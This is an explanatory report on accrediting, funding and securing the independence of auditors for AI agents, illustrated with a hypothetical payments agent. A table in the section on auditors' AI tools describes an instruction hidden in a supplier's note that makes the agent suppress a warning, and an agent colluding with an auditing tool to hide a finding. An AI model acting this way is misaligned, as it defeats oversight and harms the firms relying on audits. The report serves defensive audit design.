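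Registered auditors must follow conflict-of-interest rules, use widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, assign a team that collectively has the necessary expertise, and keep their supporting documents for at least ten years.

The agency may remove an auditor from the register for any violation of the law and may refer the violation to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give written notice of the reasons and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the decision. The agency may investigate when it receives a report of a violation, so enforcement will depend heavily on complaints, as it did in New York. A client that receives a favorable report has little reason to complain. The audit firm's employees may be the best source of complaints, and the law forbids firms to silence them or retaliate against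 them.

Licensed accountants have to register too, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on reports, independence and competence if they follow their profession's standards. They therefore don't have to follow a second set of rules, but the law relies on their general professional duty of competence to ensure that they understand AI. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has violated the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

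### California's verification organisations

SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, auditors that the state designates for their expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements and criteria. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications, their proposed benchmarks and methods, and enough documentation for the agency to verify the application.

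The criteria must cover an applicant's technical staff, its independence and its ability to assess systems "in operation". Because the last criterion concerns systems in use, the status is closer to accreditation for auditing deployments than for testing models before release.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must cover how to weigh failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence. None of these leads automatically to removal. A designated organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance or funding relevant to its independence.

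The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, which calls the framework voluntary. The law sets no deadline for the first designation and does not require any company to hire a verifier. An early draft gave developers a strong reason to hire one, because certification would have created a presumption in injury lawsuits that the developer had taken reasonable care, as the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The enacted law says only that an audit under an identified standard is relevant in such a case, but not conclusive. Companies may still hire verifiers to satisfy customers or insurers, but demand will probably be lower than it would have been under the early draft.

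### Federal licences and how to lose one

The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow only licensed organisations to carry out the assessments required of the largest developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules.

Applicants would submit a plan describing their methods, how they would keep them up to date, how they would check that a developer had corrected deficiencies, and the qualifications of their staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Auditors conducting the bill's simpler yearly compliance audits would not need a licence, only "demonstrated competence".

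The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding that:

1. the organisation's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
2. it had departed from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work;
3. a material change had compromised its independence;
4. models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation;
5. new technology had made its methods obsolete;
6. it had failed to meet its other obligations under the bill's section on verification.

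Under the fourth ground, an organisation could keep its licence if it had reported the failure and recommended adequate corrections that the developer did not make. That gives verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing. It might also lead them to list every conceivable weakness or avoid difficult clients. Revocation matters more here than in most professions because the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

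Fathom, an advocacy organisation, supports the bill because it licenses competing verifiers, lets them improve their methods and lets the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. Fathom has a stake in the idea, since the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of that bill too. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likewise prefers licensing to writing detailed technical standards into law.

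Both arguments assume that the licensing office can tell a good method from a bad one. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes how little the bill does to establish that office, and the bill does introduce the Under Secretary in its list of definitions. An understaffed office would probably license slowly or check little, and revoking a license needs even more expertise because the verifier will fight it.

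For agent audits, the fourth ground would be too harsh. An auditor can carefully test a sample of payments and still miss a fault, since reasonable assurance leaves some risk. An auditor should risk losing its accreditation when its files show that it skipped tests or signed an opinion that the evidence didn't support.

### Notified bodies in the EU

Even after accreditation, a European firm needs a national authority to verify it, designate it as a notified body, and then notify the European Commission and the other member states, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* explains. Until then, it cannot carry out the assessments of AI systems that the AI Act reserves for notified bodies.

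Firms have started this process. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced on 10 March 2026 that it was the first body accredited for AI biometric systems under the Act. Two weeks later, BSI (2026), which began as Britain's standards body, announced a temporary accreditation for the same field from the Dutch accreditation body. Both companies were reporting their own accreditation, which doesn't show how many bodies have been designated for AI. The Commission's NANDO database lists designated bodies, and counting press releases would overstate their number.

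The industry was worried about a shortage of reviewers well before then. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that it could "massively hinder" the AI Act (Taylor, 2025, in *Euro Roundup*). Its members had been through a similar designation process under the EU's medical-device rules. They also have an interest in easier designation, but they could still be right about the delays. The EU has since postponed the Act's high-risk duties.

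More notified bodies would not directly help the manufacturer, whose payments agent isn't high-risk. But their staff would learn to examine AI systems and could later use that experience to audit agents.

### What a certificate covers

Suppliers may offer the manufacturer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that their agent is safe. ISO/IEC 42001:2023 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certified company has to assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to deal with those risks, review its own performance and correct what goes wrong.

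ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, adding AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. A certification body must show that its auditors understand AI and its risks as well as management systems, and it must allow enough time to audit the client's AI activities. Accreditation bodies can use the standard to assess certification bodies.

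Like other certificates, this one is not an opinion on what an agent did during the year. The certifier might confirm that the manufacturer assesses each agent's risks, approves changes and reviews incidents, and might look at the payments agent as one of several examples. A company could follow its risk procedure but underestimate the chance of split payments, and it could keep its certificate even if the agent made them every week.

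AIUC-1, a private standard, comes closer because it is written for agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. It combines a review of controls with technical tests of the agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, publishes the standard, approves the firms that audit against it and arranges insurance for agents.

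The company therefore earns more as more businesses adopt its standard and buy cover, which gives it a reason to keep certification attainable. Insurance gives it a reason to keep the standard strict only if the company itself loses money when certified agents fail. A commission on policies would instead give it another reason to loosen the standard. Before relying on the certificate, a customer should ask who pays the claims and whether anyone outside the company reviews its choice of auditors.

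An AIUC-1 certificate for the payments software could still save the manufacturer money, much as a shared audit of the provider would, if the manufacturer's own auditor could read the full test results.

### What an agent auditor has to know

To audit the payments agent, for example, a team needs someone who understands accounts payable. That person should know that fraud often begins with a change of bank details, and that an invoice can look correct but be wrong because only part of the order arrived. Without that knowledge, the team could test the software thoroughly and never check the payments most likely to go wrong.

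The team also needs a security specialist to trace the agent's credentials and find out whether another agent, or an instruction hidden in an invoice, could make it send a payment. Security specialists don't always know how to reconcile 60,000 payments, so someone with experience of logging systems has to compare the agent's records with the bank's and look for missing entries.

Testing the model takes statistical knowledge as well. The same invoice may get a different answer on a second attempt, so one successful trial proves little. If an agent wrongly accepts a doctored invoice 1% of the time, 100 independent trials have about a 37% chance of showing no failure at all:

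$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

An auditor who didn't know this might report that the agent had "passed". With 300 trials the chance falls to about 5%.

Few people have all these skills, so accreditation should apply to teams. AB 1405 likewise calls for expertise across the assigned individuals. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed verifier subcontract specialised work while remaining fully responsible for it. This would suit an accounting firm that hired a security company for the agent audit. Whoever signs the opinion would still need to understand the specialists' work well enough to challenge it, and to refuse to sign if the answers were poor.

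### Too few auditors, and at what price

No one can reliably count qualified agent auditors until there is an agreed standard for what qualifies them. The FRONTIER Act would at least require a yearly federal report on how many verifiers held a licence, how much work they could take on and what kept others out of the market. Auditors seldom publish their prices for this work.

If an audit like the manufacturer's took 60 working days at 1,500 euros a day, it would cost 90,000 euros. Auditing 1,000 deployments a year would take 60,000 days, or about 333 full-time auditors if each can spend 180 days a year on audits. These inputs are invented, and shared audits of common software would lower both the cost and the number of auditors needed.

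The price of an audit also affects where the scoping test should set its threshold. For a deployment that could lose at most 1 million euros, a 90,000-euro audit would pay for itself only if it cut the yearly chance of that loss by nine percentage points, or prevented smaller losses worth as much on average. That seems a lot to expect every year. At that price, a 1-million-euro threshold would be hard to justify on financial grounds alone, and legislators would have to raise it or make audits cheaper.

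Entry rules add to the cost. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gave the agency's estimate that running the auditor scheme under the July 2025 version of the bill would cost 5 to 10 million dollars a year. The enacted law lets the agency set registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If the lower estimate still held and 50 auditors split the full cost equally, each would pay 100,000 dollars a year. A large accounting firm could absorb that, but a five-person laboratory skilled at attacking agents might leave the market.

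The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, has opposed the California approach since 2025. In a letter included in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, it argued that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct and sufficient resources. When Newsom signed the laws, the group again objected that California was acting before the necessary infrastructure existed, MLex (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws but preferred federal standards.

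The trade group is right about the shortage, but its case against registering auditors is weaker, since a register and rules of conduct are part of the infrastructure it found missing. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group that supported AB 1405, expected people to enter the new market once demand appeared, with some help from the state. California's long lead times also allow time for this. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. Virginia and Connecticut have started working groups and pilot programmes, according to MLex.

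If audits become compulsory too early, strict entry rules would leave companies queuing for a few firms, which could raise their prices and rush the work. Loose rules would make more auditors available sooner, but perhaps ones who had read a checklist and never tested an agent. A bad audit can be worse than none if a bank relies on it to raise the agent's limit.

The FRONTIER Act would address part of this problem by delaying its verification duty until at least a year after the government had licensed the first organisation with capacity to take a client. That could work for a handful of very large developers, but it would fail for thousands of deployers because the one-year wait would begin for all of them as soon as one licensed firm could take a single client. A rule for agents should wait until accredited firms have enough capacity to audit the deployments it covers, or apply first to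 the most dangerous ones.

Provisional accreditation would let firms gain experience in the meantime. BSI's temporary accreditation shows that accreditation bodies are willing to do something similar for AI, although agent audits would need their own terms. The accreditation body might accept a firm based on its methods and team, limit it to one kind of agent, and watch its first two audits from start to finish. The provisional status would expire after 18 months, and every report would carry the word "provisional" next to the signature.

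The firm should be allowed to defer only its proof of experience. It should have to meet the full rules on independence and record-keeping from the first day, since neither takes years of practice. The main danger is that the shortage persists and the accreditation body keeps extending provisional status because clients have no other auditors to hire. To prevent this, the body could refuse to renew the status of any firm that had not completed its observed audits, even if some companies then had to wait for an auditor.

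## Keeping the auditor independent of the company it audits

An accredited auditor may know how to test the payments agent and still have a reason to be lenient, because the manufacturer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. If the auditor reports that staff approved large payments only after the money had been sent, the manufacturer can look for a more lenient firm.

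California's new laws leave this arrangement in place. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both laws, acknowledged the conflict of interest. Governor Newsom asked experts to advise by November 2026 on whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit, and whether evaluators should work inside the companies developing the most powerful systems.

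Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s, is the usual cautionary example. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. This is a single case, so it can't show how common such conflicts of interest are.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites broader evidence from a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. One charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

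### Rules on money, jobs and time

Lawmakers and regulators have several remedies to choose from, and each leaves the company some influence.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on other business with the client | The auditor protects a larger consulting contract | The auditor still wants next year's audit |
| Cooling-off period | Staff judge their own recent work or please a future employer | The firm itself still depends on the fee |
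| Rotation | The auditor and the client grow close over many years | The client also picks the next auditor |
| Random assignment | The company shops for a lenient auditor | The company offers a bribe, or the auditor lacks the right skills |
| Payment from a common fund | The company cuts or withholds the fee | The company may still choose who gets the work |
| Re-checks by a second auditor | The auditor skips tests or misreports them unnoticed | Nobody acts when the two auditors disagree |

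American accounting law relies heavily on the limits that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed on the other services auditors can sell to companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of mandatory auditor rotation, but Congress did not adopt it.

The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, bars a large AI developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The auditor's report must list the people involved, disclose any conflicts of interest they have and explain how the firm manages such conflicts.

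That text doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer clearly counts, but a consulting contract might not. The audit clause also doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, so an auditor could lose the client after a critical report even though its fee for that report was safe. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a developer with annual revenue just above the Act's $500 million threshold, the maximum first penalty would be about 0.2% of that revenue.

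California's AB 1405 has more detailed rules. The final text, from CalMatters, prohibits an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. Reasonable pay for the audit itself doesn't count as a conflict. An auditor also can't evaluate a system or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client, so a consultancy that had set the payments agent's limits couldn't audit them.

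The law includes a cooling-off period for people who move from the client to the auditor. Someone who had managed the payments agent until March couldn't join the audit team until the following March. The rule is weaker in the other direction. People can't seek or accept a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit, but they can seek one as soon as they have signed the report. Earlier drafts would have banned such moves for 12 months after the audit.

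Long contact with a company can weaken an auditor's independence even without a job offer. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating auditors would limit these ties, but each new auditor would need time to learn how the agent works. Evaluators placed inside AI companies would learn more about the systems, but they would probably also grow closer to the people who build them.

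### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in India, already had several safeguards on paper when researchers tested a bigger change. Since 1996, factories likely to cause heavy pollution have needed a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the scheme the researchers studied, each plant hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and air, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports.

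Plants that disclosed a price paid only about 24,000 rupees on average for these audits, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 for a new system, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and kept the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. The fee covered the measurements and left a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

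In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter received 35,000, and the remaining quarter received 40,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of that year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention than implausibly clean results. Under the new system, the share of false readings was 23 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 80%.

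Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported higher pollution under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to have come from attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, in a survey about six months after the last audit visits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. They also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

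The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce each other. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still skip measurements, and a well-paid auditor whose work nobody checked could take a bribe. Re-checks alone would do little if auditors could still win clients through a reputation for leniency. A comparison outside the randomised design suggests the accuracy bonuses also helped.

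Gujarat's ordinary rules already required auditors to rotate and threatened them with decertification, yet false reports were common. Laws that list conflicts of interest but let the company choose and pay its auditor may have the same problem, especially if nobody checks the auditor's work.

### What carries over to AI agents

An auditor who depends on the manufacturer for next year's fee seems to have much the same reason to overlook late approvals as Gujarat's auditors had to overlook pollution. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. Some parts of the scheme would also work differently for AI agents.

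Re-checking past payments would be easier than re-checking pollution, because a second auditor can examine exactly the same payments as the first, while a plant's waste water can change in ten days. If the first auditor had tested 300 payments, a 20% re-check would cover 60 of them.

Tests of the agent's behaviour are harder to repeat, because its answers vary and the provider may have updated the model between tests. A disagreement between two auditors would therefore not prove that either had lied. They would need to test the same version and compare failure rates.

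A flat fee would also be harder to set. Most of Gujarat's plants were textile factories with broadly similar measurements, but one agent may have three tools and another fifty. A fund could base its fees on the number of tools and permissions. Companies would then have a reason to describe their agents as simpler than they are.

Random assignment needs enough suitable firms. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. If only two firms were accredited to audit payments agents, each company would have an even chance of getting the one it preferred. Drawing from a wider pool might assign a payments agent to a firm that specializes in hospital agents.

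The biggest difference may be that Gujarat's regulator could respond to a bad report by closing a plant or having its electricity cut off, while no authority would necessarily act on a bad report about the manufacturer's agent. The manufacturer's bank or insurer would have to respond instead, perhaps by lowering the payment limit or refusing cover. Otherwise, the reports could become more honest without making the agent any safer.

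### Assigning auditors through a clearinghouse

A proposal for AI companies would adopt two parts of the Gujarat system. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends a federal body that would accredit auditors, help fund them and assign them to audits. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support the proposed system. The memo is mainly aimed at evaluations that AI companies produce themselves or buy from firms they select.

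The memo favours private auditors with direct government oversight partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have, in its view, weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. The clearinghouse could be at risk too, because officials who can pressure an agency might also pressure a federal body that decides which auditors get work.

Voluntary membership is a more immediate weakness. Companies that expect bad reports have the most reason to stay out, and a member could leave after its first bad report. Requiring members to commit for several years would help, as would banks or insurers accepting only audits arranged through the clearinghouse. Gujarat's results came from a package that also included re-checks, so assigning auditors and paying them centrally might achieve less without re-checks.

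A common fund changes who controls the money but doesn't make audits cheaper. At the invented price of 90,000 euros used earlier, auditing 1,000 deployments would cost 90 million euros a year, however the fund raised the money. Donations could cover some of the cost, but Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support for assessments of general-purpose AI as unpredictable and says no suitable funding mechanism exists yet.

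Even a well-funded scheme could examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed one could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York City's law on hiring software, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

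The same could happen with the payments agent. If the manufacturer asked a randomly assigned auditor to test only the 10,000-euro limit, the auditor could truthfully report that the limit worked, even if the agent had been paying genuine invoices into fraudsters' accounts. The manufacturer might then use the report to defend itself after a loss. Whoever assigns the auditor should therefore also set the minimum scope of the audit.

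### When the auditor also uses AI

With 60,000 payments to examine, an auditor will be tempted to use an AI tool that can read every invoice. If the tool runs on the same model as the payments agent, an invoice that fools the agent will probably fool the tool too. Audit firms don't seem to be watching their tools closely. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which found that none of the country's six largest audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

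Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes:

- **Who controls the auditor.** Self-review gets 0, and another team in the same reporting line gets 1. An outside firm that the company hires and pays gets 2. A grade of 3 requires a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, to appoint and pay the auditor, who must also have enforceable access rights.
- **Which AI components the auditor and the agent share.** The same model, instructions, tools and hosting get 0. A different model version with shared tools, safeguards or hosting gets 1, and a different vendor's model and tools get 2. For 3, they must share no AI model, and fixed rules must check the facts that matter most. If either side won't disclose what it uses, the grade can't exceed 1.
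- **Who could have altered the evidence.** The agent's own account gets 0, and ordinary logs under the provider's control get 1. Signed records that reveal later changes get 2, and records whose origin secure hardware also confirms get 3.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, because one weak point is enough to get an undeserved clean report. An auditor appointed by a regulator would score 0 overall if it used the agent's model and relied on the agent's account of its work.

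Using the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade is simple, but it assumes that a 2 on one axis is equivalent to a 2 on another, which nobody has measured. In the researchers' calculations, some audits with a lower overall grade did better than others with a higher one. The researchers therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

The danger of shared components can be expressed as the probability that the agent and the auditor's tool both miss a fault:

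$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

Here $p_A$ is the agent's chance of missing the fault and $p_B$ is the tool's. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if their misses are unrelated. If each misses 10% of faults, so that $p_A = p_B = 0.10$, the formula becomes:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = 0.01 + 0.09\rho$$

Suppose the agent receives 1,000 doctored invoices and misses 100. With a correlation of 0, the tool would miss about 10 of those 100. At 0.5 it would miss 55, and at 1 it would miss all of them, so using it would add nothing.

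Adding more tools helps less than one might expect. With $n$ equally correlated tools, the number of truly independent opinions is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If an auditor's tools have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they are never equivalent to more than two independent tools, however many the auditor buys. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study by Guneet Kohli in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes. Those judges were scoring text, so the result may not apply to audits.

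The researchers also calculated how often the internal and outside audits in their invoice-checking example would catch and report faults the agent missed. The internal team relies on the provider's logs and an AI tool from the same model family as the agent, while the outside firm uses a different vendor's model, fixed matching rules and the most secure records.

| Fault | Internal team, same model family | Outside firm, different model |
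|---|---|---|
| An instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress a warning | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| A duplicate invoice has altered payee details | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| An operator rewrites the log of warnings | 0% | 90.0% |
| The agent and the auditor's tool secretly cooperate to hide a finding | 0% | 77.3% |

These percentages are calculated from assumed parameters, not measured in real audits. The 5.9% figure is a 9.9% chance that the tool catches the fault multiplied by a 60% chance that the internal team reports it. The 9.9% is based on the assumption that 90% of the tool's misses have a cause it shares with the agent. The 77.3% figure for the outside firm is an 85.9% chance of catching the fault multiplied by a 90% chance of reporting it.

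Other assumptions give very different results. The 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% as its two inputs vary, and the 77.3% falls to 45.8% if the outside firm's AI tools share more blind spots with the agent. The zeros come from assuming that ordinary logs contain no usable trace of those two faults. The calculation also leaves out manual tests, so 5.9% is not an estimate for internal auditors who compare invoices with delivery records by hand.

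By the same method, an outside firm that used a model from the agent's family, with tamper-evident records, would catch and report 8.9% of the faults it was worst at finding. An internal team with a different model, fixed rules and the most secure records would manage 51.6%. This suggests that changing the tools and records can matter more than hiring an outside firm.

Gujarat gives a reason to doubt the assumption that a client-paid firm reports 90% of the faults it finds. If 29% of all readings under the old system hid a violation, auditors missed or concealed at least 29% of the violations and reported at most 71%. Replacing 90% with 71% would lower the 77.3% figure to about 61%. The comparison is rough, because Gujarat's auditors often skipped measurements, while the 90% applies to faults the auditor has already found. Still, the 77.3% figure may make client-paid auditors look better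 than they are.

An auditor of the payments agent could rely less on AI by using ordinary software to compare invoice amounts, orders and bank details, and having people examine the cases that need judgment. Any AI tool should run outside the manufacturer's and provider's systems so that neither company can change its instructions. The auditor should test the tool on invoices with planted faults and on clean ones, then report both missed faults and false alarms, because a tool that flagged every invoice would never miss a fault.

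### Checking the payments agent's auditor

Suppose the manufacturer chooses an accounting firm and agrees to pay it 90,000 euros. The firm plans to use another vendor's AI model with its own software, and to rely on the provider's ordinary logs to see when staff approved payments. The manufacturer's bank could ask for the following check before accepting the report:

1. **Who chose the auditor, and who pays?** The manufacturer does both, so the firm gets a 2 for control. The bank could raise this to 3 by appointing and paying the auditor itself and securing the auditor's right to see the records.
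2. **What else does the firm sell to the manufacturer?** If it helped to design the payment limits or approval process, it should decline the audit. It should also disclose any other income from the manufacturer.
3. **Where have the team members worked, and where do they want to work?** Nobody should have helped to run the agent in the past 12 months. A ban on joining the manufacturer for 12 months after the audit would go further than California's law.
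4. **What do the auditor's tools share with the agent?** The different vendor and separate software earn a 2, provided that the agent's provider confirms which model it uses.
5. **Who could have changed the evidence?** The bank can supply payment records directly, but the approval times come from logs that the provider could rewrite. This gives the evidence a 1.
6. **Who will check the auditor?** A second firm should re-test a random fifth of the sampled payments, and the first firm should not know which ones.

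The overall grade is 1. A different auditor working from the same logs would not raise it, so the manufacturer would first need better records from the provider.

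## Giving the auditor access to systems, records and staff

The manufacturer can show an auditor its own files at any time, but the provider holds the logs that show when staff approved large payments. The manufacturer should secure the auditor's right to read those logs when it buys the agent.

### What to ask for

| What the auditor needs | What it is for | Who has it | What the contract should secure |
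|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents and permissions | Finding other agents that can instruct the payments agent | The manufacturer; the bank knows which credentials can make payments | A list of every agent inside the purchased software |
| Settings and prompts (the agent's written instructions) | Seeing whether the 10,000-euro limit is fixed code or only a sentence | The manufacturer has its limits, the provider has the prompts | The right to read the versions in force on any date in the audit period |
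| Tool-call logs | Reconstructing what the agent did, and in what order | The provider, if it hosts the agent | A complete export, with records kept for 18 months |
| Test copy of the system | Trying doctored invoices without moving money | The provider | The same versions and settings as the live agent, with no connection to the bank |
| Change records | Finding out when the agent's behaviour may have changed | All three companies, each for its own part | Dated notice of every change to the software or model |
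| Incident files | Learning which failures people already know about | All three companies | Reports of similar failures at the provider's other customers, without their names |
| Private interviews | Hearing how people work in practice | The manufacturer's approvers and the provider's engineers | Interviews without managers present, and a ban on retaliation |

The 18 months allow for the delay between a payment and its audit. If the audit covers a calendar year and the auditor starts work the following March, payments from early January are already 14 months old. By then, a provider that kept logs for only six months, the minimum in the AI Act, could have deleted all logs from before September.

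The test copy also has to match the live agent. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", where a new tool or a looser filter changes a system's behaviour even though the model stays the same. The auditor should compare the versions and settings of both systems on the day of the test. The provider shouldn't be able to watch the tests, because it could then adjust the agent to pass them next year.

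The model's developer is the hardest party to require access from, because the manufacturer usually has no contract with it. The provider does have a contract with the developer, and can at least pass on any warnings about known faults and a record of which model version answered each call. LegiScan's summary of the Illinois Act mentions access requirements, but only for audits of large AI developers, so the manufacturer's auditor would still depend on contracts.

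### From queries to model internals

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send a system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also gives them the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and lets them observe its internal calculations or retrain it. Grey-box access falls in between. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to material such as documentation, training data and the developer's test results.

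With only query access, the auditor of the payments agent could submit 300 doctored invoices to the test copy. If the copy rejected them all, the auditor could conclude that the agent rarely accepts invoices of that kind under those settings. The auditor could not tell from this result how the agent handles other kinds of fraud, or whether staff approved large payments last year.

Grey-box access could show why the agent rejected the invoices. Suppose the auditor switches off a filter that screens incoming documents, and the agent then pays 40 of the next 100 doctored invoices. The protection evidently depends on the filter, so the auditor needs to find out who can disable it and whether anyone did so during the year.

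Internal records and interviews help an auditor establish what has already happened, such as whether the right person approved each sampled payment before it was made. Access to the model's internals helps more with questions about how it would behave in untested situations. An auditor with the weights can search more systematically for inputs that make the model fail, although researchers still understand only part of what happens inside these models.

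Deeper technical access is therefore not always more useful. In the manufacturer's audit, the auditor should seek the logs and approval records first. Access to the weights is probably not worth a long dispute with the developer.

AI developers have given outside evaluators more access since 2024. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presented outside assessments mainly as a way to check claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the access included raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working on a problem.

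### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published a scale that links the depth of an audit to the confidence a reader can have in it. They designed it for companies that develop the most advanced AI.

| AI Assurance Level (AAL) | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
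| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, incident information, interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, detailed computing records, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
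| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. AAL-1 was already achievable when the paper appeared, and the paper expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. It said that if large investments began soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

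At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on what the company says, and the authors concede that some other fields would not call this an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and checks that the tested system is the one in use. The manufacturer's audit should work the same way on a much smaller scale, since it covers one deployment rather than a whole AI company.

AAL-2 also assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. This assumption is weak for a payments agent, because an employee who steals through the agent will try to hide it. The bank's records reduce the problem, since neither the manufacturer nor the provider can rewrite them.

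A company might also show the auditor its best-behaved system and leave out a riskier one. Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to find undisclosed systems:

- Account for the company's computing power, so that a large hidden training run leaves an unexplained gap.
- Draw random samples from logs and development records.
- Compare what the company publishes with its internal documents.
- Protect employees who report hidden systems, and pay rewards for such reports.
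- At AAL-4, inspect facilities at short notice.

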